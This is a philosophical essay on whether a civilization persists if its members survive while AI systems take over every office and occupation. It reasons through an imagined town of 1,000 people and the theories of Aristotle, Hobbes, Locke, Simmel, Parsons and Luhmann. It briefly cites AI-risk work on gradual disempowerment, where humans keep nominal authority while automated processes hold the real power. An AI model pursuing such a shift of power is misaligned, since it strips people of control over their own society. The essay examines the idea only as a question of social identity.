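# Does a civilization survive if its people live on but AI takes over their roles?

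## What it means to replace a society's roles or its members

Societies outlive their members. Judges retire and farmers die, others take their places, and after a century nobody from the earlier generation is left, yet people still speak of the same country. A society's people can also remain while someone else takes over their work, offices and decisions. Conquerors have done this to many communities, and AI systems might do it on a larger scale.

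If AI completely took over people's roles in a country, everyone there could still be alive and have enough to eat. Its courts would still decide disputes, its firms would still ship goods and its laboratories would still publish results, but AI systems would run them all without humans. Would this be the same civilization with new staff, or would the old one have ended at some point without anyone dying?

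Writing on AI risk already describes something close to this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes an outcome in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilization goes, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces the name for the slow version, "gradual disempowerment", to Kulveit and colleagues (2025). Those works are mainly about power. Whether the civilization survives is a different question, and a version of it is much older than AI. Georg Simmel, one of the founders of sociology, observed in *The Persistence of Social Groups* that individuals can preserve themselves completely while their group weakens and falls apart, and that a group can stay in full force while its members decline.

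### The basic terms

A *role* is a position in a society with tasks, powers and expectations attached. The sociologist Everett Hughes (1937), in *Institutional Office and the Person*, described its formal version, the office, as "a standardized group of duties and privileges" that falls to a person in certain defined situations. A village postmaster, for example, must open the post office on time and sort the mail, and may refuse a leaking parcel. These duties and powers stay the same when a new postmaster takes over. The *occupant* is whoever or whatever holds the role at a given time. Hughes noted that people judge the holder of a great office against earlier holders and against the popular idea of the office. They could hardly do this if the office were just the person in it.

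A *function* is what an activity or role contributes to keeping the society going. The anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, in *On the Concept of Function in Social Science* (1935), took the definition from physiology. The stomach secretes gastric fluid, and the function of this activity is to turn the proteins in food into a form the body can absorb. Similarly, refuse collectors empty bins, and the function of their work is to keep down rats and disease. Radcliffe-Brown added that one practice can have different functions in different settings, and gave the example of celibacy in the early Christian Church and in the Roman Catholic Church of his day. This means a practice can continue while its function changes.

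A *member* is an individual who belongs to the society. A newborn is presumably a member of her village, though she has no job in it. Theories differ on whether belonging requires a role and on what counts as one (being somebody's daughter might count).

An *institution* is a lasting system of connected roles and rules. A school is one, with its head, teachers, pupils and timetable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an institution, roughly, as a structure of differentiated roles "occupied by human persons". Read strictly, that phrase excludes a court with no humans in it. Having human members may be a real requirement, or the phrase may be there only because no one had other candidates in mind.

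A society is more complete than an institution such as a hospital. According to the same entry, a society arguably has to reproduce its own membership, have its own language and educational system, support itself economically and be, at least in principle, politically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Social Institutions* allows that a society may import physical goods, and that a people under an empire might remain a society if its governance kept some integrity and distinctiveness. These allowances would not extend to relying on others for culture or education. This limit matters for AI because, if a country's children learn everything from AI teachers, whether the country still has its own educational system depends on whether the AI counts as part of the country.

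A *civilization* is a large society together with its institutions and culture over many generations. Historians treat ancient Egypt as one civilization through some three thousand years of changing dynasties. This implies *persistence*, meaning that Egypt remained the same civilization over time, as a bicycle remains the same bicycle when its owner repaints it.

### Being the same and being similar

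Persistence is easy to confuse with resemblance. *The Unimportance of Identity*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If you paint one of them red, it is still the same ball, though it no longer looks the same. Philosophers call exact likeness qualitative identity, and being one and the same thing numerical identity. Persistence is numerical identity over time.

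*Identity Over Time* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains Aristotle's distinction between accidental changes, which a thing survives, and essential changes, which end its existence. Painting a house is an accidental change, and burning it to the ground is an essential one. The question is then whether AI taking over a civilization's roles is more like an accidental change or an essential one.

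Resemblance alone is not enough to establish whether a society has survived, because it can mislead in both directions. Joshua Rust (2023), in *Institutional Genidentity*, asks whether ancient Roman marriage and the modern love marriage could be stages of one institution, even though their functions, powers and defining rules differ greatly. If they could, an institution can persist even when it no longer looks much like its earlier self. Broadview Press' *The Identity of Animals and People* (2011) describes the opposite case. A club stops meeting, and several years later some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Despite the near-perfect resemblance, it is unclear whether the old club has resumed or a new one has begun.

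Further research into the club's history wouldn't help either, since the example stipulates that all the relevant facts are known. Its members could declare an answer, but the declaration would be arbitrary, and the question looks empty. Parfit thought most people would readily accept this about nations. On his account, a nation's existence consists only of people sharing a territory and living together in particular ways, and someone who knew everything those people did and said would have no further fact about the nation to discover. Of these elements, the people and the territory would remain after an AI takeover, but the ways of living together would change.

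Some of these questions may still have answers. Giulia Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, argues that the answer often depends on what a group is based on. Suppose a prize committee switches from majority voting to unanimity. If its charter permits either method, the same committee persists, but if the charter forbids unanimity, the body that votes by the new method is a different one. Lasagni concedes that charters are the easy case. Many groups are based partly on unwritten habits and beliefs, and civilizations surely are.

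Philosophers disagree about whether a group stays the same even when only one member is replaced. In another of Lasagni's examples, a member of a journal's editorial board retires and someone else takes the seat. Philosophers who identify a group with its members are inclined to say that it is no longer the same board. Those who focus on the group's structure say it is the same board, because the seats and the relations between them have not changed.

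### A town of 1,000 people

An imagined town of 1,000 residents helps in comparing the alternatives. It has 100 offices and occupations, including magistrate, mayor, midwife, baker, teacher and farmer, each with between one occupant and several dozen. Small children and the very old hold none. The 100 roles exclude family and friendship, so a resident who loses a post may still be a mother, brother or neighbour.

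Now let fifty years pass, in four different ways.

In the first version, succession, the original residents have died and their descendants hold the 100 roles. The magistrate learned the work from the previous magistrate, and the baker's grandmother once had the same job.

In the takeover version, the original 1,000 people are all still alive, and AI systems hold all 100 roles. (Good medicine could explain the survival; ordinary births and deaths would introduce a second change by making the residents a mix of the original people and their children.) The court still sits on Tuesdays, and the bread is still ready at six. Residents bring lawsuits, buy loaves and send their children to school, but none of them judges, bakes or teaches for the town.

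Disappearance also leaves the original 1,000 people alive, but their town has no court, bakery or school. Machines in each house supply residents with food and everything else they need, and no one rules on disputes anymore. The position of magistrate no longer exists, so neither a human nor an AI holds it.

In the last version, abandonment, residents and roles are both gone. The buildings stand empty.

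The fifty years matter because pace may affect the answer. If AI takes over two roles a year, the other 98 stay as they were during any given year. Simmel illustrated this kind of change with letters. A group made up of a, b, c, d, e can become m, n, o, p, q and still count as the same group if it changes one element at a time, passing through m, b, c, d, e, then m, n, c, d, e, and so on. He applied the scheme to laws, customs and political forms as well as to members, and doubted that anyone could justly call a group the same if everything changed at once. But he also distrusted "gradual" as an explanation. He thought slowness explains how people come to regard the group as persisting. A slow takeover may therefore differ from a fast one only in being harder to notice.

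### Takeover and disappearance

In a role takeover, the role continues but passes from a society's members to outsiders or AI. In a role disappearance, nobody holds the role because it no longer exists or makes sense. A rough test is whether a resident could still apply for the job. If outsiders or AI take over as a town's magistrates, a resident with the right training could in principle hold the position again. If the town no longer has a court, someone would have to found one first.

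A role can disappear even though its function is still performed. When towns installed electric street lamps, the lamplighter's position vanished, but the streets stayed as bright as before. The automatic telephone exchange is a less clear case. It connects calls, which was the human operator's main task, but callers do not greet it, complain to it or rely on its discretion. It seems more natural to say that the operator's role disappeared and that a machine performs its function.

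AI systems are harder to classify, because people can talk to them, ask them for reasons and come to expect things of them. A program that prints a parking fine whenever a meter runs out resembles the exchange. An AI that hears the driver's excuse, has the power to cancel the fine and must explain its refusal looks much more like a person who holds an office. The two systems differ in how far the old role's powers and expectations have passed to them along with the role's tasks, and that can be a matter of degree.

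A person can also keep a role in name only. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority while actual power has moved to automated processes. The pattern predates computers. Hughes wrote of offices so ritualized that their successive holders are more symbols than responsible agents, and cited the sultan and the emperor of Japan. He also observed that an office can become purely symbolic only if some other office handles unexpected events. Suppose a town reports 100 human officeholders, but the mayor signs whatever an AI has drafted, and the AI decides what to do when the river floods. Most of the mayor's role has then already passed to the AI.

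### Persistence, belonging and value

Someone who says the takeover town "isn't our town any more" could mean that the town has ceased to exist, that it still exists but the residents no longer belong to it, or that it has become a bad place for them to live. These claims are about persistence, belonging and value respectively, and each can be true without the others.

Suppose the old members of a chess club have all resigned but still drink in the clubhouse bar every evening, while newcomers play the matches and elect the committee. The club persists, but the drinkers no longer belong to it. It is not obvious whether the 1,000 residents of the takeover town are in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what constitutes an institution from what maintains it: the justices constitute the United States Supreme Court, and the citizens help to maintain it by accepting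 its authority. Residents who obey an AI magistrate might likewise help to maintain their court, though none of them is part of it. A theory of membership has to settle whether that is enough for them to belong.

Radcliffe-Brown held that a society's parts may work together smoothly without the society being good. He remarked that a tribe practising cannibalism and sorcery could possibly be more unified than the United States of 1935. A takeover town that runs perfectly may therefore be a fine place to live or a dreadful one. Much could depend on whether the residents can still change how the roles are carried out or take them back, which the description of the town leaves open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter the objectives, the rules and the delegation itself. Residents of two takeover towns could get the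 same bread and the same verdicts even if only one town's residents could dismiss the magistrate.

Parfit would go further and deny that persistence matters in itself. He argued that if a fact about identity just consists in other facts, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance. To care whether the word "same" applies, on his view, is to treat language as more important than reality. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that the other facts can matter because together they make up something that matters, such as a person's survival. Someone who applies Johnston's view to civilizations could grieve for a lost one even if every resident were content. The dispute is about how much a civilization's persistence should count in judgments of value, and it arises only for people who treat persistence and value as separate questions.

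### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Theory offers criteria for calling a society the same and shows what accepting each criterion commits a person to. Law provides decisions that courts and states had to make because property, debts and treaties depended on them. Parfit compares such decisions to a rule that a sound system remains the same if its new parts cost less than half the original price. That rule is useful but doesn't settle what a sound system is. Historical cases show what happened to communities that lost their roles but kept their people. Experiments can test whether customs survive when every member of a group has been replaced, and which changes lead people to stop calling a group the same. Observation of AI in use shows how many roles it has actually taken over. But researchers must decide what counts as persisting before they can measure it. For this reason,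 Graeme Cumming and Garry Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, start their framework with a clear definition of a system's identity and numerical thresholds for its collapse. No experiment can by itself settle a question of identity, because two people can accept every result and still disagree about which continuities make a civilization the same one.

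## Theories that locate a society in its roles

A *role-based view* holds that a society persists as long as its system of roles keeps working, whoever fills them. On this view, the takeover town, where AI systems hold all 100 roles, is the same town it was fifty years earlier. But hardly any of the thinkers behind the view held it in this pure form. Most said something about who filled the roles, usually in passing, because they had only human candidates to consider.

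### Aristotle's constitution and Hobbes's sovereign

The identity of cities came up for Aristotle in connection with contracts. When a democracy replaced a tyranny, some people refused to honour the old agreements, on the ground that the tyrant had made them and not the city. Aristotle, in *Politics*, took this as a reason to ask what makes a city the same one over time. He thought it superficial to look only at the place and the inhabitants. A city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so when the form of government changes in kind, the city is no longer the same, even if the same families live in the same houses. He compared it to a chorus that performs a tragedy and then a comedy: the singers may be identical, but it is a different chorus. (He left it open whether the new city should honour the old contracts.)

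This sounds favourable to the takeover town, which has kept all its offices, but I doubt it is.

Aristotle defined a constitution as the arrangement of a city's offices, especially the highest, and classified constitutions by who holds supreme power, such as the people in a democracy or the few in an oligarchy. Suppose the town used to be a democracy and its offices have kept their names and duties, but the people no longer rule through them. By Aristotle's classification, the town's constitution has changed, and so it is a different city.

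Aristotle's definition of a citizen supports the same conclusion. A citizen is someone who shares in the administration of justice and in offices, among which he counted sitting on a jury and in the assembly. Living in the city does not make someone a citizen, since slaves and resident aliens live there too, and neither does the right to bring a lawsuit. Residents of the takeover town have only residence and that right. They might claim to be like the old men whom Athens had relieved of public duties, and whom Aristotle called citizens in a qualified sense, but a city made up only of retired citizens is hard to fit into his scheme. He defined a state as a body of citizens sufficient for the purposes of life, so if nobody in the town is a citizen, there is no state, unless the AI systems are the citizens.

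For Aristotle, bakers and farmers hardly matter to a city's identity. He thought the best state would deny citizenship to craftsmen and labourers, although no state could do without them. This is an ugly view of workers, but it implies that AI could take over most of the 100 roles without changing the city's identity. That identity would come into question when AI began to replace citizens in the jury and the assembly.

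Thomas Hobbes narrowed the matter to a single role, that of the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, called sovereignty the soul of the commonwealth and held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. In the chapter *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a commonwealth, he described what follows when an enemy wins a final victory and that protection ends. The commonwealth dissolves, and its members are like a carcass after the soul has left it. They may all be in good health. (John Locke disagreed, and thought a society could outlast its government.)

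On Hobbes's account, every office below the sovereign is administrative. He argued that if an enemy captures a monarch who has not given up the right to rule, the subjects must keep obeying the magistrates he appointed earlier, because they govern in his name and not their own. AI magistrates and tax collectors acting for a human assembly would be in a similar position, and the commonwealth would easily survive their taking over these roles. The assembly also could not give up its sovereignty by accident. If it granted a liberty that left it unable to protect its subjects, Hobbes held that the grant would be void unless the assembly openly renounced or transferred the sovereignty itself.

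Those who have the right to rule may lack the power to protect. For example, an assembly could still meet and vote when only the AI can stop a riot or keep out an invader. Hobbes thought that people look for protection wherever they see it, and that their obedience follows. He was also blunter about assemblies than about kings. Once someone suppresses an assembly's power, he argued, its right perishes too, because the assembly no longer exists. The residents might then be subjects of a new commonwealth, much like a conquered people who have accepted the victor's terms.

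Hobbes's theory might allow the new sovereign to be a machine. He opened *Leviathan* by asking why we shouldn't say that automata, which move by springs and wheels, have an artificial life, and he described the state itself as an artificial man. But he regarded human beings as both the matter of a commonwealth and its makers. After a takeover they are still its matter, but whether they are still its makers presumably depends on whether they authorized the AI to rule.

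### Radcliffe-Brown's organism

Twentieth-century anthropologists were interested in roles such as midwife and uncle, which neither philosopher had cared much about. Radcliffe-Brown explained how a society continues by comparing it to a body.

An animal, Radcliffe-Brown argued in 1935, is a collection of cells, and its structure is the set of relations between them. Cells die and others replace them, but their arrangement stays similar for as long as the animal lives. The activity of the cells and organs, which we call life, maintains this arrangement. A society's units are individual human beings, and its structure is the set of relations that connect them into a whole, such as those between father and son, buyer and seller, or ruler and subject. People die or leave and others enter, but the structure continues because trials, funerals, trade and the rest of social life keep renewing it.

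Radcliffe-Brown described an animal as a collection of units arranged in a structure, and explicitly denied that the animal is the structure itself. He did not repeat the point for societies, but his analogy between animals and societies makes little sense unless it carries over. If it does, a society has a structure but is not identical to it, so a set of AI systems that reproduced all of a town's relations would have a structure like the town's but would not necessarily be the town.

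Still, the units of a society do change, so one could ask whether AI systems might become new units. In his later address *On Social Structure*, Radcliffe-Brown (1940) counted the relations among the queen, workers and drones of a beehive as social phenomena, and limited only the scope of anthropology, his subject, to the human kind. His broadest definition covers relations between individual organisms, which includes bees and excludes software. That wording may be only weak evidence against counting AI systems as units, because he had no reason to consider software in 1940.

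He named two points at which the analogy fails, and both matter for AI.

Radcliffe-Brown notes that an anatomist can study an animal's structure to some extent without observing how it functions, whereas most social relations can be observed only in action. You can map where people live, but you can't see the relation of buyer to seller until somebody buys something. So on his terms, the old human system of roles doesn't still exist in the takeover town beneath the AI's activity, ready for use. If no resident ever acts as magistrate, the relation of human magistrate to human defendant doesn't exist there.

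Radcliffe-Brown also noted that a society can change its structural type without any break in its continuity, whereas a pig does not become a hippopotamus. He therefore held that societies do not die as animals do. A society in severe disorder normally struggles towards some new order, and may change its type on the way. He allowed rare exceptions, such as an Australian tribe overwhelmed by white settlers, and added that a larger society can absorb a smaller one.

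This second admission seriously weakens a role-based view, because if a society can survive a change in the type of its structure, then having the same structure cannot be what makes it the same society. Radcliffe-Brown never quite says what does. He comes closest in 1940, when he remarks that some continuity of structure survives even the most revolutionary changes.

Much of this continuity would remain in the takeover town. The 1940 address includes every relation between persons in the social structure, and describes a man who is a citizen of England, a husband and father, a bricklayer, a Methodist, a voter and a trade unionist. If AI lays the bricks, he loses one of these positions and probably his union membership, but keeps the others. Radcliffe-Brown used "individual" for the biological organism and "person" for all of someone's social relations together. In his terms, a takeover leaves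 every individual intact but removes some of the relations that make up each person. This looks like a change of structural type, which a society can survive. But the society survives here because the people and many of their ties remain, and the AI's competence in running the court contributes little to that.

### Simmel and the impersonal office

Simmel, who had pointed out in 1898 that a group can perish while its members are safe, also argued that some groups last so long partly because they make their offices impersonal. His best example is the Wars of the Roses in fifteenth-century England. The power of the House of Lords was attached to particular noblemen, so a battle that killed half the nobility also took away half of the Lords' strength. The Commons did not depend on particular people and ended up the stronger house. The maxim that the king never dies likewise makes the man on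 the throne an interchangeable carrier of the kingship.

Simmel saw that members give up individual importance in exchange for this security. The more anonymous someone is, he wrote, the better suited he is to step into another's place. He was thinking of one burgher succeeding another, but a post that any competent person can fill is also the easiest kind to hand to an AI. The interchangeability that protects an institution when its members die therefore also exposes it to takeover. A healer whose patients come because they trust her in particular leaves a large gap when she dies, and for the same reason she is harder to replace with a machine.

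A later point in the essay seems to me more important. Simmel argues that the division of labour makes each individual dependent on the group and also gives the group a strong interest in keeping the individual. AI takeover removes only the group's need for the individual. Residents still need bread and verdicts, but the bakery and the court no longer need residents except as customers. The roles can keep working perfectly even though the group has lost one of its two reasons to hold together.

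How much harm this does may depend on the group's history. Simmel thought that a group is at risk when its unity depends too heavily on one condition, as when a formerly rich family breaks up after losing its money. He also thought that frequent change makes a group better able to withstand further change. A people who have always understood themselves through their work might therefore cope worse with AI taking over their roles than a people whose occupations have changed every generation. Simmel illustrates this mechanism but doesn't really test it.

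Although Simmel was interested in impersonal offices, he insisted that ultimately only individuals exist. He thought law, language and the church exist only in people's minds, even though they look like products of something above individuals. We talk about "the state" as a single thing because its interactions are too many and too tangled to trace. If someone could separate the interactions from the individuals, nothing would remain. On this view, the AI-run court cannot persist simply as an office. Either the AI systems are individuals whose dealings with one another and with the residents help make up the group, or the court persists only in the minds of the residents who believe in it and use it.

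### Four ways for a society to end

In 1950 David Aberle and four co-authors published *The Functional Prerequisites of a Society*, which tried to work out what every society needs by asking what would put an end to one. They defined a society as a group of human beings who share a self-sufficient system of action. The system must be able to outlast any individual's life, and the group must recruit its members at least partly through their own sexual reproduction. (A monastery fails on this last point.)

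"The Functional Prerequisites of a Society" (Aberle et al., 1950) lists four conditions that would end a society: the extinction or dispersion of its members, their apathy, a war of all against all, and absorption into another society.

Two of these are easy to rule out in the takeover town. Its 1,000 residents are alive and still live there, so there has been no extinction or dispersion. There is also no war of all against all, since the court settles disputes, presumably well.

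Apathy is harder to judge, because residents who do none of the town's work may look apathetic when some of them might be desperate for a job that no longer exists. In *The Social System*, the sociologist Talcott Parsons (1951) drew heavily on the 1950 paper, though he said he departed from it rather radically. He defined withdrawal by its effect on others, who have to do without what they expected from the person who withdrew, and not by the state of mind behind it. When a human baker stays in bed, the neighbours have no bread. The residents of the takeover town could all stay in bed without depriving anyone of anything, so even extreme listlessness would not affect the system of roles.

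Parsons argues that a social system must meet some minimum of its members' needs because it needs enough of them to take part. He compares an unmet need to a spring under growing pressure, which at some point breaks, so that the person drops out. If AI systems did everything, the society would no longer depend on its residents' participation, and Parsons's reason for meeting their needs would disappear. The society might still feed them and keep them safe because someone designed it to, but it would no longer stop working if it neglected too many of them. Parsons also requires a social system to be compatible with the lives of its "component individual actors", but this requirement would cover the residents only if they still counted as components.

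Parsons's terms leave room for doubt about that. He treated a status and its role together as a unit of the social system, and generally not as an attribute of whoever holds it. An actor, seen socially, is a bundle of such units. Replacing the magistrate therefore does not by itself change which units the system contains. But Parsons also thought that culture has to become part of people's personalities, and that knowledge in books is not enough. By that standard, it would count against the town's survival if the residents never learned the law because the AI knew it.

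Absorption, the last of the four, is the hardest to apply to AI, because a collection of AI systems is not a society under the 1950 definition. Its members are not human and do not reproduce sexually. If the town owns the systems, there is no second society to absorb it. If a foreign company runs them, the case for absorption is strong, since the town's system of action is no longer self-sufficient and another society controls it. Other definitions would give a different answer. According to *What is a Society* (2025), many animals have to know every fellow member individually, while humans use markers such as gestures, rituals and dress to establish who belongs. By that standard, a town that kept its accent and festivals could still count as a separate society even if foreign machines did all its work.

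The definition therefore gives less support than it first appears to for counting the human residents of the takeover town as a society. They can have children, but they lack a self-sufficient system of action of their own unless the AI counts as their equipment. A village that buys a tractor and learns to build and repair it is still self-sufficient, while one that relies on a thousand hired foreigners for its food, law and teaching is not. If the residents and the AI were instead counted together as a single society, it would still recruit *partly* by birth, but it would no longer be a group of human beings, and the first words of the definition would have to change.

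### Luhmann's society without people in it

Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who had studied with Parsons, argued in *Social Systems* (1984) and later books that a society consists only of communications. In his theory, people are not parts of society, because their bodies and minds are systems of a different kind and belong to its environment.

For Luhmann, a communication combines a piece of information, someone's act of conveying it, and an understanding of the difference between the two. No single mind contains all three. Society continues as long as communications keep producing further ones, as when a verdict refers to earlier verdicts and invites an appeal, or a payment makes another payment possible. Luhmann thought communication could not continue without people's minds, but he did not consider those minds part of it.

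If this is right, replacing a human judge with an AI does not remove a part from society, because the judge never was a part. The only question is whether communication continues. In *Artificial Communication* (2022), Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist who worked with Luhmann, argues that algorithms matter because they can act as partners in communication, and that they can do this without thinking. A search engine, for example, draws on what huge numbers of people have written, linked and clicked on, so it can give an informative answer that no person had in mind.

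Luhmann and Esposito together offer the strongest support for the view that the takeover town persists. Residents sue, buy and ask questions, AI systems answer, and the communications continue. But Esposito's algorithms depend on human contributions, and people would supply fewer and fewer of these in a complete takeover. Her typical case also has a human on one side, so it doesn't settle the case of AI systems that exchange messages only with one another.

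The other problem is that Luhmann's answer applies to world society rather than to a particular civilization. He held that there is now only one society because communication connects everyone, so the end of a particular civilization would be at most a change inside it. He also didn't count people as parts of society, so we can't infer from its survival whether they have lost their place in it. His view secures persistence partly by giving up the idea of membership that made people worry, and someone who asks whether *our* civilization will survive probably wants more than continuing communication.

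### What counts as surviving?

Two objections to functionalism, the approach that explains social practices by their contribution to the whole, bear directly on all this.

Robert Merton, a sociologist sympathetic to functional analysis, argued in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949) that functionalists had been too quick to call particular practices indispensable, because different arrangements can serve the same function. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, set out the reasoning in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). A typical functional argument about the town would be that it is working properly, that it can do so only if something settles disputes, that human magistrates would settle them, and that the town therefore has human magistrates. The conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show only that the town has something that settles disputes, which could be a council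 of elders or an AI.

So functional analysis cannot show that a society needs humans to fill its roles, and neither can the fact that humans have filled them in every society so far. The sociologist Melvin Tumin (1953) criticized a similar inference about inequality. He wrote that because every known society distributes its goods unequally, people had come to assume that inequality must be inevitable and useful, and that American sociologists had examined the premises only casually.

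Giving a society's roles to AI can still make a difference. Merton also distinguished manifest functions, which people intend, from latent ones, which they do not. His example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which may not bring rain but does bring a scattered people together. An irrigation system could supply the water without bringing anyone together. Likewise, an AI court may reach the same verdicts as a human court but no longer give a dozen residents the habit of weighing their neighbours' quarrels. Two institutions have the same function only in certain respects, and one would have to list those respects before calling the AI court an equivalent.

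Hempel's more serious objection is that when functionalists say a practice helps a society to survive or work properly, the claim is empty unless they say independently what survival is. If a society survives as long as it still has people in it, almost nothing is necessary for survival, but if it survives only by keeping everything it has now, then everything is necessary, including the lamplighters. We have a rough independent standard for animals, because we can usually tell a living pig from a dead one. Radcliffe-Brown had conceded that societies do not die in that sense, and that nobody could yet measure objectively how well a society's parts work together. He had also admitted in 1940 that sociologists had not faced the difficulty of saying what "a society" is, such as whether the British Empire was one society or many.

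Some replies were published before Hempel wrote. Radcliffe-Brown called his approach a working hypothesis, meaning that researchers should look for the function of a practice without claiming that every practice has one. That is a fair defence of a research method, but it doesn't help us determine whether the takeover town has survived. The four terminating conditions of Aberle and his co-authors are a better reply, since anyone can look for dispersion or civil war without first deciding what is functional. Parsons offered a more abstract standard, under which a system disintegrates when the boundary between it and its environment disappears. He called structural-functional theory a second-best kind of theory, to be used until sociologists understood social processes better, and he repeatedly admitted that the limits beyond which a society breaks down were unknown.

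*A Macro‐Level Functional Theory of Societal Disintegration* (1996) applies the functionalist framework to the forces that pull societies apart, such as segregation and domination, rather than those that hold them together. In *What Is Society?*, Peter Turchin, who collects historical data on independent political units, holds that such a unit collapses when cooperation disappears, most importantly among its elites. Historians can apply this standard to Rome or the Maya.

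I think these replies largely answer Hempel for ordinary historical cases. They work less well for a takeover by AI, because each depends on first deciding who belongs to the society. Apathy means apathy among the society's members. Parsons's boundary could include only the residents, or both the residents and the AI. Turchin's cooperating elites could be the systems that run the court and the granary, in which case the town is doing very well. They could also be the town's most influential human families, who may not have had to cooperate on anything for thirty years.

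## Theories that locate a society in its members

On a *member-based view*, a society persists as long as its people, or their recognized successors, remain connected to one another. The AI's skill at baking is irrelevant to this test. The takeover town seems to pass it easily because all 1,000 residents are still there, though the result depends largely on what "connected" means.

### Locke's two dissolutions

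Hobbes thought that a commonwealth dies with its sovereign. John Locke instead distinguished the end of a government from the end of a society in *Of the Dissolution of Government*, the last chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that individuals become a society by agreeing with one another to act as one body, which then sets up a government.

Locke thought that if a society dissolves, its government does too, just as the frame of a house can't stand once a whirlwind has scattered its materials. If only the government dissolves, the people may set up a new legislature with different members, a different form, or both. He thought foreign conquest was almost the only thing that destroys a society. The conquered can no longer maintain themselves as one independent body, and each has to look for safety in some other society.

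On this account a town could lose all its magistrates and still be the same society, as long as the agreement held. An AI takeover would threaten the government once it reached lawmaking. Locke held that only those whom the people have appointed may make laws for them, so if AI systems began to legislate without being appointed, the residents would owe them no obedience and could set up a new legislature. A human assembly kept for show would not count as a legislature, because Locke thought a legislature needs freedom to debate and time to finish its business.

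Locke also called the legislature the soul that gives a commonwealth its form, life and unity, and wrote that death follows when it is broken. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a society can outlive its government. Perhaps he meant that the society survives for a while, with the right to rebuild its government, and lapses if it never does. He thought a society could preserve itself only through a settled legislature and fair enforcement of its laws. The takeover town has fair enforcement, but its residents may no longer have a legislature of their own, and it is unclear how long Locke would have thought a society could last without one.

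Locke ends the *Second Treatise* by asking where power goes when a government forfeits it. He answers that it returns to the society as a whole and never, while the society lasts, to separate individuals. So he needs "the people" to be something that can hold power between governments without holding any office.

### A committee of three

Metaphysicians who ask what sort of thing a group is have mostly considered groups smaller than a society. According to Pagano (2023), the vast majority think that a group is a single thing, while a minority think that it is just its members, several things with one name. If Jean resigns from a three-person committee with Ruth and Omar and nobody replaces her, most people would say that the same committee now has two members, and a theory of groups should be able to explain why.

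Katherine Hawley argued in *Social Mereology* (2017) that a committee is a material object and that its members are literally parts of it, as cells are parts of a dog. Critics had objected that a part of a part is also part of the whole, so a judge's arm would be part of the Supreme Court. Hawley accepted this, and said that if someone asked how many arms the Court has, eighteen would be a more plausible answer than none. The arm is a part but not a member, because it has no vote, and she left it to constitutional lawyers to explain the difference.

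So when Jean resigns, the committee loses a part. Some philosophers think that a sum can't lose parts and remain the same sum. Hawley replied that nobody denies that cells are parts of a dog just because a dog's cells change, and she saw no reason to hold committees to a stricter standard. She preferred the view that there are vast numbers of overlapping groups, each with its own start and end. One ends on 1 June and another carries on without Jean. Which one people mean by "the committee" depends partly on their interests and conventions.

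Hawley also allowed for groups that include things as well as people, such as a university with its buildings and equipment, and for groups that begin as people alone and add other things later. In the takeover town, the residents form one object, and the residents and the AI systems form a larger one. "The town" could refer to either.

Another part of Hawley's argument poses a problem for the view that a civilization survives as long as its members do. Two Massachusetts transport boards had exactly the same members, and Hawley suggested that they were one object in two roles, just as Boris Johnson was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament in 2015. Johnson stopped being mayor in 2016 but continued to exist. By the same reasoning, the object that the residents compose could continue to exist but stop being a town, or a civilization, if being one is something that a collection of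 people does.

Nikk Effingham proposed in 2010 that groups are sets. The obvious candidate, {Ruth, Omar, Jean}, fails at once, because a set with different members is a different set, and the committee would have ended on 1 June. Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, explains how Effingham gets round this. He identifies the group with a set of pairs, each of which joins a time to the set of people who are members at that time:

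{⟨May, {Ruth, Omar, Jean}⟩, ⟨June, {Ruth, Omar}⟩, …}

(The full version uses instants instead of months, and has a separate list for every possible world to cover who might have joined.) The large set doesn't change when Jean resigns. Jean is just included in an earlier entry and missing from a later one.

Hanschmann objects that sets are usually thought to be eternal, while clubs and committees come to an end. Effingham answered that some sets are located in space and time, roughly where their members are. A more serious problem for this question is that there are too many such sets. One of them lists the committee up to May and a football team from June onwards. Likewise, one set lists the town's residents throughout the fifty years, and another lists the human officeholders and then the AI systems that replaced them, if those systems count as social beings. Effingham's theory identifies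 the kind of thing a group is, but it doesn't determine which of these sets is the town.

Isaac Wilhelm has worked out two theories that divide a group into moments. In *The Stage Theory of Groups* (2020), a group is a fusion of stages, each of which is some individuals at one time. The May trio and the June pair are then parts of one committee that extends over time. In *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups* (2022), Wilhelm explores a more radical option, on which a group is just some individuals at a single time. Strictly speaking, the May and June committees are then two groups, and so are this morning's committee and this afternoon's, even if the members are the same.

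Wilhelm uses *counterparts* to explain how ordinary statements about a group's past members can still be true. "The committee used to include Jean" is true if, at some earlier time, a counterpart of today's committee included her. A counterpart is a group that resembles today's committee at least as closely as any other group at that time does, and what counts as resemblance varies with the context. Hanschmann objects to a similar theory on the grounds that this isn't really survival, because survival requires one and the same thing to continue.

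Under counterpart theory, whether the takeover town survives depends on what the speaker is talking about. The residents resemble the townspeople of fifty years ago in their faces, names and memories, while the AI systems resemble the old officeholders in what they do. Someone talking about families and someone talking about the court could both be right that their town is still there, though the first would mean the residents and the second the AI systems.

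August Faller, who also defends a stage theory, argued for it from groups that split, as churches sometimes do. Before a church divides, there is surely only one congregation, and it would be odd to say that there had been two all along. Stage theorists can avoid saying so and still let both later churches trace their history to the earlier one. An AI takeover looks rather like such a split, because it separates the people from their offices. A philosopher can therefore believe that a group at any moment is nothing but its members, and still leave open whether the residents or the AI-run offices are the old town.

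### When structure and members come apart

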